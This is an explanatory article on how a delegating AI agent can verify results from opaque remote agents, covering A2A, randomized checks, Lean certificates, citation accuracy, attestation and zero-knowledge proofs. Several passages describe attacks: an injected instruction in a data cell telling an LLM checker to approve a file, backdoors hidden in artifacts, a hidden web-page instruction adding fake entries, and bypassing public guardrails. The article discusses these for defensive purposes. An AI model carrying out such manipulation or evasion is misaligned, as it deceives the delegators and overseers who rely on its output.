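# Checking the work of opaque remote agents from the results they return

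## What a delegator can and cannot see

Delegation between AI agents happens when one agent hands a task to another, often at a different company. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as web search, databases and code. The delegator is the person or agent that hands over the task and must later decide whether to accept the result. The remote agent does the work on someone else's systems and returns an artifact, such as a file, code patch, dataset or report. The vendor is the company or person that operates the remote agent and is responsible for it. A remote agent is opaque when it shows the delegator none of its reasoning, tools, memory or intermediate steps.

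Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs new suppliers of machined parts and orders a table of 1,000 supplier records from a remote agent. Each row should hold a company's legal name, registration number, address, contact, and the expiry date of its quality certificate. The data must come from official registers and the bodies that issue the certificates. The purchasing agent also sends a confidential list of the manufacturer's current suppliers so that the remote agent can leave them out of the table. The remote agent must not pass that list on. It later returns a file with 1,000 tidy rows.

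### What passes between the two agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for orders of this kind. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, that June. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports more than 150 supporters, but supporting a standard takes less work than using it. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that 5 of 22 AI firms used it.

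An exchange starts with the agent card, a small structured text file that the vendor publishes, normally at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name and provider, its skills, the addresses where it takes orders and how to log in. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the current version, describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", but the vendor makes that estimate itself. Vendors can sign their cards cryptographically, which ties the card to whoever holds the key and exposes later tampering but is not evidence of skill. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most of the companies he had examined published a card with only a single generic skill for their documentation.

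After reading the card, the purchasing agent sends a message. A message is one turn of communication in either direction, made up of parts that each hold text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The remote agent can answer a quick question with a message. For 1,000 supplier records, it would more likely open a task, which is a unit of work with an ID, a current status, a history of the messages exchanged and, eventually, one or more artifacts.

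A task is always in one of nine states. It is "submitted" once the remote agent has acknowledged it and "working" while the agent processes it. Two states, "input required" and "auth required", pause the task until the delegator supplies more information or a login. Four end it: "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected". The ninth, "unspecified", means the state is unknown.

The remote agent reports these changes itself. "Completed" therefore records the vendor's opinion that the work succeeded, and A2A has no state for the delegator's opinion. "Rejected" means that the remote agent declined the task, not that the delegator refused the result. If the purchasing agent finds forty defunct companies in the table, it can't reopen the job, because a finished task never restarts. It has to create a new task that refers to the old one. *Life of a Task*, a page of the A2A Protocol documentation,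 presents this as a benefit because each request stays tied to one fixed set of outputs, which does help anyone who keeps records of a vendor's past work.

An A2A artifact needs only an identifier and at least one part. It may also carry a description and free-form metadata, but the core format has no dedicated field for sources, test results or a record of how the work was done. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents behind A2A. They reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol carries too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check the answer. They would still choose A2A again.

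The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately allows agents to withhold their internal workings from a delegator. Its guiding principles include "opaque execution", which means that agents work together on the basis of declared capabilities and exchanged information, and need not share "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A vendor could still return a log of its agent's steps as a second artifact, or define an extension to the protocol for that purpose. But the core protocol does not require this, and a log written by the vendor is still the vendor's own account of the work.

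### Why vendors keep the work closed

The plainest reason to hide an agent's work from a delegator is commercial. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that an agent's intermediate results can be trade secrets, and that exposing its internal states can give attackers something to exploit. It also describes customers who try to copy an agent by sending it a series of innocent-looking tasks designed to extract its instructions or its way of reasoning. A visible reasoning trace would give these customers much of that information.

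Privacy is another reason, since the remote agent may draw on personal data that European data protection law or American health privacy law forbids it to show. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists protecting data and intellectual property among the protocol's advantages. The vendor may also have bought part of the work from somebody else and not want its client to know who supplied it.

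Delegators also benefit from opacity. When two agents interact only through cards, messages, tasks and artifacts, each side can rebuild its own system without breaking the other's, and the delegator can send its next task to a competing vendor. The Linux Foundation (2025) launched the A2A project with this promise that agents could work together regardless of platform, vendor or framework. But the vendor can also replace the model behind the address with a cheaper one, and the card will show a new version number only if the vendor chooses to issue one.

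### Four questions about a delivery

An outcome check is any test of the artifact, or of the state of the world afterwards, that does not look at how the agent did the work. The purchasing agent performs one if it checks fifty of the rows against a company register. Process visibility is access to the steps the agent took, such as its actions, tool calls or written reasoning. The purchasing agent would have some if it could read a reliable list of the pages the remote agent opened.

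How far outcome checks go depends on what the delegator wants to know. It may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Is the result right? The companies should exist and the fields should be correct. Outcome checks address this directly, provided the purchasing agent has something to compare the rows with.
2. Did the vendor make it as agreed? The order called for official registers. A row that the remote agent copied from an old marketing list may happen to be correct, and it will then pass any comparison with the register.
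3. What else did the agent change or disclose? It might have written to suppliers in the manufacturer's name, or sent the confidential list to a subcontractor. Side effects of this kind need leave no mark on the table.
4. Will the next result be good? One correct table is some evidence, but the vendor may change the agent before the next order. Buyers tend to fall back on reputation here, meaning the public record of a vendor's past work.

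A good answer to one of these does not settle the others. A table can be accurate but stolen, or it can follow the agreed method exactly and still be wrong because the register was out of date. Tomašev and colleagues describe a nastier combination, the backdoor, in which an agent completes the task but also hides a weakness in the artifact for someone to exploit later. A check can detect corrupted data because it makes the work worse, but a delegator who tests only whether the software does its job will accept software with a backdoor, because it still works.

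### Accepting bad work and refusing good work

Even on the first question, whether the result is right, a check can lead the delegator to accept bad work (false acceptance) or reject good work (false rejection). Both terms assume a standard for good work, which the delegator has to set. The purchasing agent might, for instance, call a table good if no more than 10 of its 1,000 rows contain an error.

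Suppose that 90% of the deliveries from some group of vendors are good, and that the delegator's check passes 95% of good deliveries and 30% of bad ones. Out of 200 deliveries, 180 are good and 20 are bad. The check passes 171 of the good ones and 6 of the bad ones, so the delegator accepts 177 deliveries, of which 6, or about 3.4%, are bad. In general, if *g* is the share of deliveries that are good, *a* the chance that a good one passes and *b* the chance that a bad one passes, then

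bad share of accepted work = (1 − *g*)*b* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

which here is 0.03 / 0.885. Without any check, 10% of the accepted work would have been bad, so the check removes roughly two thirds of the problem. It does so at a price. The delegator refuses 23 deliveries, and 9 of them, or 39%, were sound. Each of those 9 is a possible dispute with a vendor who did nothing wrong.

The 3.4% figure depends on both the check and the vendors. If vendors deliver good work only half the time, 24% of the work the delegator accepts after the same check is bad. Starting from the original figures, a check that passes 15% of bad work instead of 30% would lower the bad share to 1.7%. Keeping the old check but finding vendors whose work is good 95% of the time would lower it to 1.6%. Over this range, choosing better vendors helps about as much as improving the check, so a delegator can work on whichever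 is easier.

The tolerable share of bad entries depends on how the purchasing agent uses the table. If it only draws up a shortlist, a person can still remove a bad entry, but if it pays deposits to the listed companies, it may never get the money back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a task's reversibility, and want stricter controls wherever an agent's actions are hard to undo.

The 30% also rests on an unstated assumption that faulty work was not designed to pass the check. One threat from a malicious agent that Tomašev and colleagues list is "verification subversion", where the artifact contains text that manipulates the AI system assigned to evaluate it. One cell of the supplier table could hold an instruction to approve the whole file, and a language model reading the rows might follow it. A pass rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to work designed to manipulate the checker.

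### Ways of monitoring and verifying

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also classifies the methods a delegator could use. It is a design proposal and gives no error rates, but it helps place opaque delegation among the alternatives. Tomašev and colleagues first sort monitoring along five axes, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

| Axis | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
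| Target | Outcome: validate the final result | Process: track intermediate states, resource use and methods |
| Observability | Indirect: infer progress from changes in a shared environment, such as a file system | Direct: status queries, notifications or a live stream of events |
| Transparency | Black box: inputs and outputs only | White box: reasoning traces, decision logic and memory |
| Privacy | Full transparency: the agent reveals its data and intermediate artifacts | Cryptographic: the agent proves correctness without revealing the data |
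| Topology | Direct: monitor only the agent that took the order | Transitive: rely on signed statements from intermediaries about their subcontractors |

On this grid, an A2A order with an opaque vendor sits at the light end for target and transparency. It sits at the intensive end for observability, since the purchasing agent can query the status at any time or receive every update live, but the updates are only the remote agent's own reports that it is working or has finished. The order doesn't fit naturally on the privacy axis, because the vendor reveals no intermediate data and by default provides no proof about it.

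A delegator sees even less when the work is subcontracted. If the vendor passes the certificate dates to a second agent, the purchasing agent has no contract with that agent and may not know about it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the vendor monitor its subcontractor, forward a signed report, and remain liable to its client for the whole job. The purchasing agent would then rely on the vendor's ability to check other people's work, which it cannot see either.

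They think the work one AI agent delegates to another is currently too opaque for robust oversight, partly because the delegator cannot tell incompetence from malice. They consider it essential to monitor the process when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. But they concede that a model's written reasoning does not always match what goes on inside it, so even white-box access can mislead.

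Monitoring covers the whole life of a task. Verification is the step that closes it and releases payment, and the paper distinguishes four kinds:

- Direct inspection of the outcome suits work that the delegator has the tools and the competence to evaluate. Code with a set of tests is the standard case, and looking up supplier rows in a public register is another.
- A trusted third party can do the inspecting when the delegator lacks the expertise or the access. This could be a specialised auditing agent, a human expert or a panel. For the supplier table it might be a firm with a subscription to the certificate databases.
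- A cryptographic proof can establish that a particular program, run on a particular input, produced the output. It is related to attestation, a signed statement, backed by hardware or cryptography, about what program produced an output. Either would leave open whether the register that the program read was correct.
- In a consensus game, several agents judge the work and the reward goes to those who gave the majority answer. Each does best to give the answer it expects the others to give, and the designers hope that this will be the true one. If the judges share a blind spot, they can earn the reward and be wrong together.

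All four work better when the delegator thinks about verification before it delegates a task. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", the delegator hands off a task only if its outcome can be checked precisely, and otherwise splits it until the pieces can be. "Find us good suppliers" fails that test. "List 1,000 companies with their registration numbers and certificate dates" comes much closer, but it leaves the purchasing agent with the hard part of deciding which suppliers are good.

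Where disagreement remains likely, one proposal is for the vendor to put up a financial stake before starting. The work then counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and stakes a matching sum. A delegator that doesn't check the work therefore accepts it by default. If an error surfaces after the period ends, the vendor's reputation score falls, but the vendor keeps the money.

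## Results that carry evidence of their own correctness

A delegator who must challenge a delivery within a fixed period needs a check it can finish in that time. The vendor can help by returning an evidence-bearing artifact, a result that comes with something that makes checking it less work than redoing the task. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors, but his audience could confirm the product with a pencil without knowing how he had found them.

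Evidence of correctness is useful only if checking a result costs much less than producing it. Delegation saves money only when the vendor's price, *p*, plus the cost of checking, *c*, is less than *r*, what it would cost the delegator to do the task itself. The vendor will also charge for any extra work needed to provide the evidence. The evidence must be hard to fake, so that a vendor with a wrong result can't pass the check. Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as a property of the task. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code allow what they call "trustless" delegation, while open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive oversight.

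Nobody has proved that checking a result is easier than producing it in general. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and Lance Fortnow's blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) still listed it as unsolved. A delegator can work without a general proof, because it needs checking to be easier only for the task at hand.

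Here are the main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What the delegator does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Runs a small program that checks every step | The formal statement may differ from the question |
| Certificate | Tests a piece of data against the original input | The input may misdescribe the world |
| Reproducible calculation | Runs the vendor's code again | The code repeats its own mistakes |
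| Citation | Opens the source and compares it with the claim | The source may be missing, irrelevant or mistaken |
| Bare explanation | Reads it | Almost anything |

### A random check of a matrix product

Some results need no extra evidence, because the input and the output are enough. Suppose a delegator sends two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The vendor returns a table *C* and says that it is the product *AB*. Multiplying the tables by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a cheaper check in 1977:

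1. Once *C* has arrived, toss a coin *n* times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two columns differ.

Each of the three multiplications takes about *n*² steps. For a small case, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the vendor returns 51 in the last place. There are four possible columns *r*:

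| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

If *C* is wrong, one round of the check catches the error with probability at least one half. The difference *D* = *AB* − *C* then has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*, so entry *i* of *Dr* is *d* times the *j*th coin toss, plus terms that don't depend on that toss. With the other tosses fixed, the two outcomes of the *j*th toss give values that differ by *d*, so at most one of them can be zero, and the check misses the error only when the value is zero. The probability that *k* independent rounds all miss the error is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

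With *n* = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion steps, or 0.6% of the trillion needed for the full multiplication. The chance of accepting a wrong product is below one in a million. A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, though computers that round decimals need a small tolerance. So in the formula for the bad share of accepted work, *a* is 1 and *b* is at most 2⁻²⁰. Even if only one in ten of a vendor's products were right, fewer than one in 100,000 of the accepted ones would be wrong. The choice of vendor therefore hardly matters here, though it mattered a lot with the imperfect check in the earlier example.

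The coin tosses do have to come after delivery. A vendor that knew *r* in advance could choose an error that *r* doesn't detect.

### A certificate that no solution exists

Suppose a shipper asks a remote agent to split 1,000 chemicals between two trucks so that no two chemicals that react with each other travel together. In mathematics, this is called two-colouring a graph. The chemicals are points, a line joins each reacting pair, and the trucks are the colours. If the agent finds a split, the shipper can check it against its list of reactions. But if the agent answers "impossible", it may have given up.

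The agent can support the answer that no split exists by returning a cycle with an odd number of chemicals, such as five where A reacts with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. The delegator checks that all five pairs are in its own list of reacting pairs. It then puts A on truck 1, which forces B onto truck 2, C onto truck 1, D onto truck 2 and E onto truck 1, but E reacts with A, which is already there. Starting with A on truck 2 only swaps the truck numbers, so no split exists, however the other 995 chemicals react.

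Dénes Kőnig proved that a graph without an odd cycle always has a two-colouring, so the remote agent can always return either a two-colouring or an odd cycle. Finding the cycle takes little extra work. The agent starts with one chemical and works outward, putting the chemicals that react with each one on the other truck and recording which chemical led to which. When it finds a reacting pair on the same truck, it traces both chemicals back to where their paths meet. The two paths and the reacting pair form an odd cycle.

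With three trucks, a successful split is still easy to check, but nobody knows a form of short certificate that covers every impossible case. Some impossibility proofs are enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a colouring problem about Pythagorean triples with a computer proof of about 200 terabytes, which is evidence in the strict sense but takes a lot of computation to check.

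### From program checking to certifying algorithms

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Proving a program correct on every input is hard, so their checker checks only the answer the user has just received. It may run the program on other inputs, but it has to be faster than any known method of solving the problem, which prevents it from redoing the work.

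One of their examples asks whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers "identical", the checker asks it more questions to find a relabelling that turns one network into the other. If the program answers "different", the checker picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program always gives the expected answer. If they are identical, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so the program has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. Twenty rounds again bring the risk of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million.

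Blum and Kannan assumed a fixed program, whose answer to one question can't depend on what the checker asked before. A remote agent may remember earlier questions, so not all of their checkers work for delegation. The network test does, because remembering earlier questions doesn't help the agent guess a hidden coin toss.

George Necula and Peter Lee applied a similar idea, which they called proof-carrying code, to untrusted software in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy that states, for example, which parts of memory a program may touch. A programmer then sends code together with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The owner's computer derives the statement that needs proving from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes it. This prevents the programmer from attaching a valid proof about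 a different, harmless program. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered code is still safe. Checking took only milliseconds for packet filters, which are small programs that sort network traffic. The proofs covered only safety, so a filter that discarded the wrong packets could still pass.

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer, as the two-colouring agent did with its odd cycle. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher learned the value of this when an early test in their software library LEDA wrongly reported that some networks could not be drawn without crossing lines. A later version returned either a drawing without crossings or a forbidden pattern that rules one out. *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by Ross McConnell, Pascal Schweitzer, Mehlhorn and Näher, argues that the checker should be so simple that its own correctness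 is easy to establish. The user then has to trust the short checker but not the long program, as a delegator would like to do with an opaque vendor.

### The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026

The clearest success for this approach came when AI companies began to publish major theorems from models they had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The author writes the definitions, statement and proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean has several independently written kernels, so a sceptical reader can check a proof with more than one.

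On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that formalising the proof and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours, and that anyone can now run the check instead of taking the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

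In October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so the exponent always grows in proportion to *n*. The model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

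Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which is also formalised in Lean. Its page on the preprint site Hexagon has the label "Human understanding: some parts". Because Lean can check the proof, a reader can accept the theorem before anyone fully understands the proof. According to the same page, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Lean can't confirm this, because the certificate would be just as valid if a person had written the proof. Confirming how a result was produced takes separate evidence, such as an attestation.

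The history of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows what the Lean check added. The conjecture states that a low-degree polynomial with values between 0 and 1 and enough variation always has a variable with substantial influence on its value. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein thought they had a proof in 2019, but they retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson recorded in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

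In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof and that the system then improved the result twice. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he did not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

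Without Lean, a reader has to work through the prose or rely on someone who has. Fortnow recalled in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of one manuscript, and that with some famous results he gave up and trusted the authors and other readers. Either approach is hard to apply to the 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI released on October 6. The company withdrew three of them within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that one, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. They also found that OpenAI had published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs, which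 left outsiders with very little information about how the others were produced.

### Whether the formal statement matches the question

The kernel checks the statement as written, which may not be the one the delegator intended. Suppose a shop orders a proof that its billing program never charges a negative amount, and the vendor represents prices as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem "price minus discount is at least zero" then holds for any discount, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof, even though the real program might still charge a negative amount when the discount exceeds the price.

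Assumptions can cause the same trouble. The software repository *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP", a problem that Fortnow still counts as open. Its description mentions "zero `sorry`", meaning that the proof contains none of the placeholders Lean allows for missing steps. It also mentions two axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. The repository describes both as classical results with published proofs, but Lean's kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the axioms as written. An axiom slightly stronger than the published theorem may be false, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, but an expert still has to judge whether they are true.

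The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also needed this kind of check, because its formal statement has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. A definition that let one step do unlimited work would make the theorem trivial. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound on the running time is weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that even the paper's faster version of the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search until the variables and clauses number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, far more than any computer can store. The theorem, though true, would therefore not help a delegator who wanted a faster 3-SAT program.

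Four days after OpenAI's October 6 release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The Next Web found a simpler kind of mismatch in the Navier-Stokes case, where the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

A delegator can reduce the risk by writing the formal statement itself before delegating the task, much as the computer's owner does in proof-carrying code. The vendor must then prove exactly that statement, without extra axioms. If the delegator is unsure of the wording, a second person can formalise the question independently, and Lean can check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. Both people might still misunderstand the question in the same way, but they only need to read a statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

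### Calculations that the delegator can run again

Most delegated work doesn't produce a theorem. A vendor that returns a sales forecast could include the data, the code and a list of the software versions it used, so that the delegator can rerun the calculation. Rerunning it may take as much computer time as the original run, but it saves the labour of designing the analysis and exposes a vendor that made up the number. A matching number shows that the code produces the forecast from the data, but the code may still count every returned item as a sale, and each rerun will repeat that mistake. Software tests have a similar weakness if the vendor wrote them.

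Even a rerun often fails. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues (2019) tried to run more than 860,000 Jupyter notebooks from GitHub, which are documents that mix code with its results. About 24% ran without an error and only 4% gave the same results as before. Nobody had prepared most of these notebooks for a stranger to run, so a vendor who packages the software properly should do much better. Still, the delegator should try the rerun before counting the code as evidence.

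### How often citations hold up

For the supplier table, the natural evidence is a link in each row to the company's entry in an official register. Opening a link is much quicker than finding the right company, although checking the full table at one minute a row would still take almost 17 hours. The link is useful only if the page exists, supports the row and is accurate, and it should lead to a site the vendor can't edit. A certificate with the issuing body's digital signature would be better, since the purchasing agent could check the signature automatically.

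Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested AI systems that search the web and write answers or reports with references, checking whether the cited web addresses exist. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open. Between 3% and 13% of the links failed to open and were also missing from the Internet Archive's record of old pages, which suggests that the model invented them. Deep research agents, which carry out many searches before writing a long report, gave more links per question than simpler search tools but invented a larger share of them.

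A cited page may exist and still not support the claim. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Mingxuan Du and colleagues had a language model compare statements in research reports with the pages they cited. Across the leading products, roughly three quarters to nine tenths of citations supported the statements they were attached to. *DeepTRACE* (2025), by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found a lower range of 40% to 80%. The two studies used different questions and matched claims to sources differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements in medical answers from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it gave.

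These systems are older than the best models of late 2026, which may cite more accurately. But at 80% accuracy, a report with 40 citations would contain about eight that don't support their claims, and nothing on the page would distinguish them from the other 32. A program that only tests whether links open would miss any unsupported claim whose link works. Someone has to read the sources, or at least a random selection of them, because an unchecked citation mainly shows the delegator where to look.

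### Why a fluent explanation adds little

A remote agent may instead return a paragraph explaining that it consulted the official registers, removed duplicates and confirmed every expiry date. This should reassure the purchasing agent only to the extent that such a paragraph comes more often with good work than with bad. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is weak evidence that the work is good. Suppose such a paragraph comes with 99% of good tables and 97% of bad ones. If 90% of tables are good, reading the paragraph raises the probability that this one is good to about 90.2%. By contrast, a wrong matrix product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds of Freivalds's check.

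*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reserves the word "verifiable" for work that a delegator can check with "evidence outside the model's own narrative". Asking the same model whether it succeeded doesn't meet that standard.

Explanations can even make a delegator's decisions worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system's recommendations with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so they would also raise false acceptance.

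An explanation becomes useful when it contains something the delegator can test. A vendor can write "I checked every certificate" without having checked any. If it instead writes "I removed 14 companies whose certificates had expired, and here are their certificate numbers", the purchasing agent can look up those 14 certificates.

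## Evidence about how a result was produced

Looking up those 14 certificates shows whether the vendor told the truth about them. It doesn't show how the table was produced, including whether the other rows came from official registers, as the order required, and which model the vendor ran.

Evidence about origin is most useful for the rows nobody checks. If the purchasing agent knows that one agent with a good record produced the whole table, it has some reason to expect the unchecked rows to be about as good as the checked ones.

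### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a delegator confirm which program ran on a computer that it cannot inspect. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Phones use such areas to guard fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure, which for the supplier table would run like this:

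1. The vendor loads a program into the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program does the work and computes another hash from the order and the finished table.
3. The hardware puts both hashes into a document and signs it with a key that the vendor cannot reach.
4. The purchasing agent checks the signature with a public key from the chip maker or cloud company.
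5. It computes the measurement of the program it expected, using the published source code, and compares this with the measurement in the document.
6. It hashes the order it sent and the table it received, and compares the result with the other hash.

If everything matches, the expected program produced this table from this order. The vendor can't reuse a document from an honest run, because the hash of a different table would not match.

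The delegator still has to trust whoever makes the hardware and holds the signing keys. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of verifying AI computations and found that industry uses trusted hardware most. They also warned that attackers have broken Intel's version, SGX, through side channels, which are indirect clues such as the timing of a calculation. An attacker who obtained a signing key that way could sign a false document.

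### Proving that a safeguard ran

Step 5 requires public code, but vendors want to keep their agents private. Proof-of-Guardrail, a system by Jin and colleagues, therefore splits the program into a public wrapper and the vendor's private agent. The wrapper runs in the protected area and contains a guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's responses or tool calls. The wrapper loads the private agent only after the hardware has taken the measurement. The delegator can then confirm, without seeing the agent's instructions, that the advertised guardrail ran.

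Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud, and then tried to cheat it:

| What they changed | Check that failed | Attempts detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of the order and response | 100 of 100 |

Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent (18.5 times as much), but the difference hardly matters for an order of 1,000 supplier records.

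Jin and colleagues warn that Proof-of-Guardrail is not proof of safety. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious vendor can practise against it until harmful responses get through. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.

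In the experiment, the wrapper ran in the protected area, but the language models ran elsewhere. The agent called GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the guardrail called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. The signed document shows that the wrapper sent these requests but not which model answered them, so someone buying a particular model can't use it to confirm that they got that model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the delegator to decide whether to trust the outside services.

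In a simpler design, from Liu and Yu's *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the vendor's server signs a hash of each output as it leaves, using a key that the agent never holds. In a test where one agent found another through its A2A card, the signed records raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. In a later dispute, the delegator can show that the vendor released that exact file. But the design assumes that the vendor's signing software is trustworthy, and Liu and Yu grant that a signature "cannot establish that an output was benign". If a hidden instruction in a web page led the agent to add a fake supplier to the table, the server would still sign it.

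### Zero-knowledge proofs of a computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically which program produced an output without revealing the program's secrets. The delegator relies on the mathematics of the proof instead of trusting the hardware. For a language model, the secrets are the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the vendor to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the delegator's prompt.

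The method resembles Freivalds's check of a matrix product. The vendor commits to the intermediate values of the calculation and then answers random questions about whether they are consistent. If a step is false, some answer will fail the check, except with negligible probability. The questions come from a hash of the vendor's commitments, so the vendor can't choose its values to suit the questions. This also lets the delegator check the proof later without contacting the vendor.

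Until recently, producing such proofs took too much computing time to be practical for large models. According to Xia and colleagues, the most capable system they knew of took roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times the computing time of running the model normally, but the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference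 prototype for MoE models* that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

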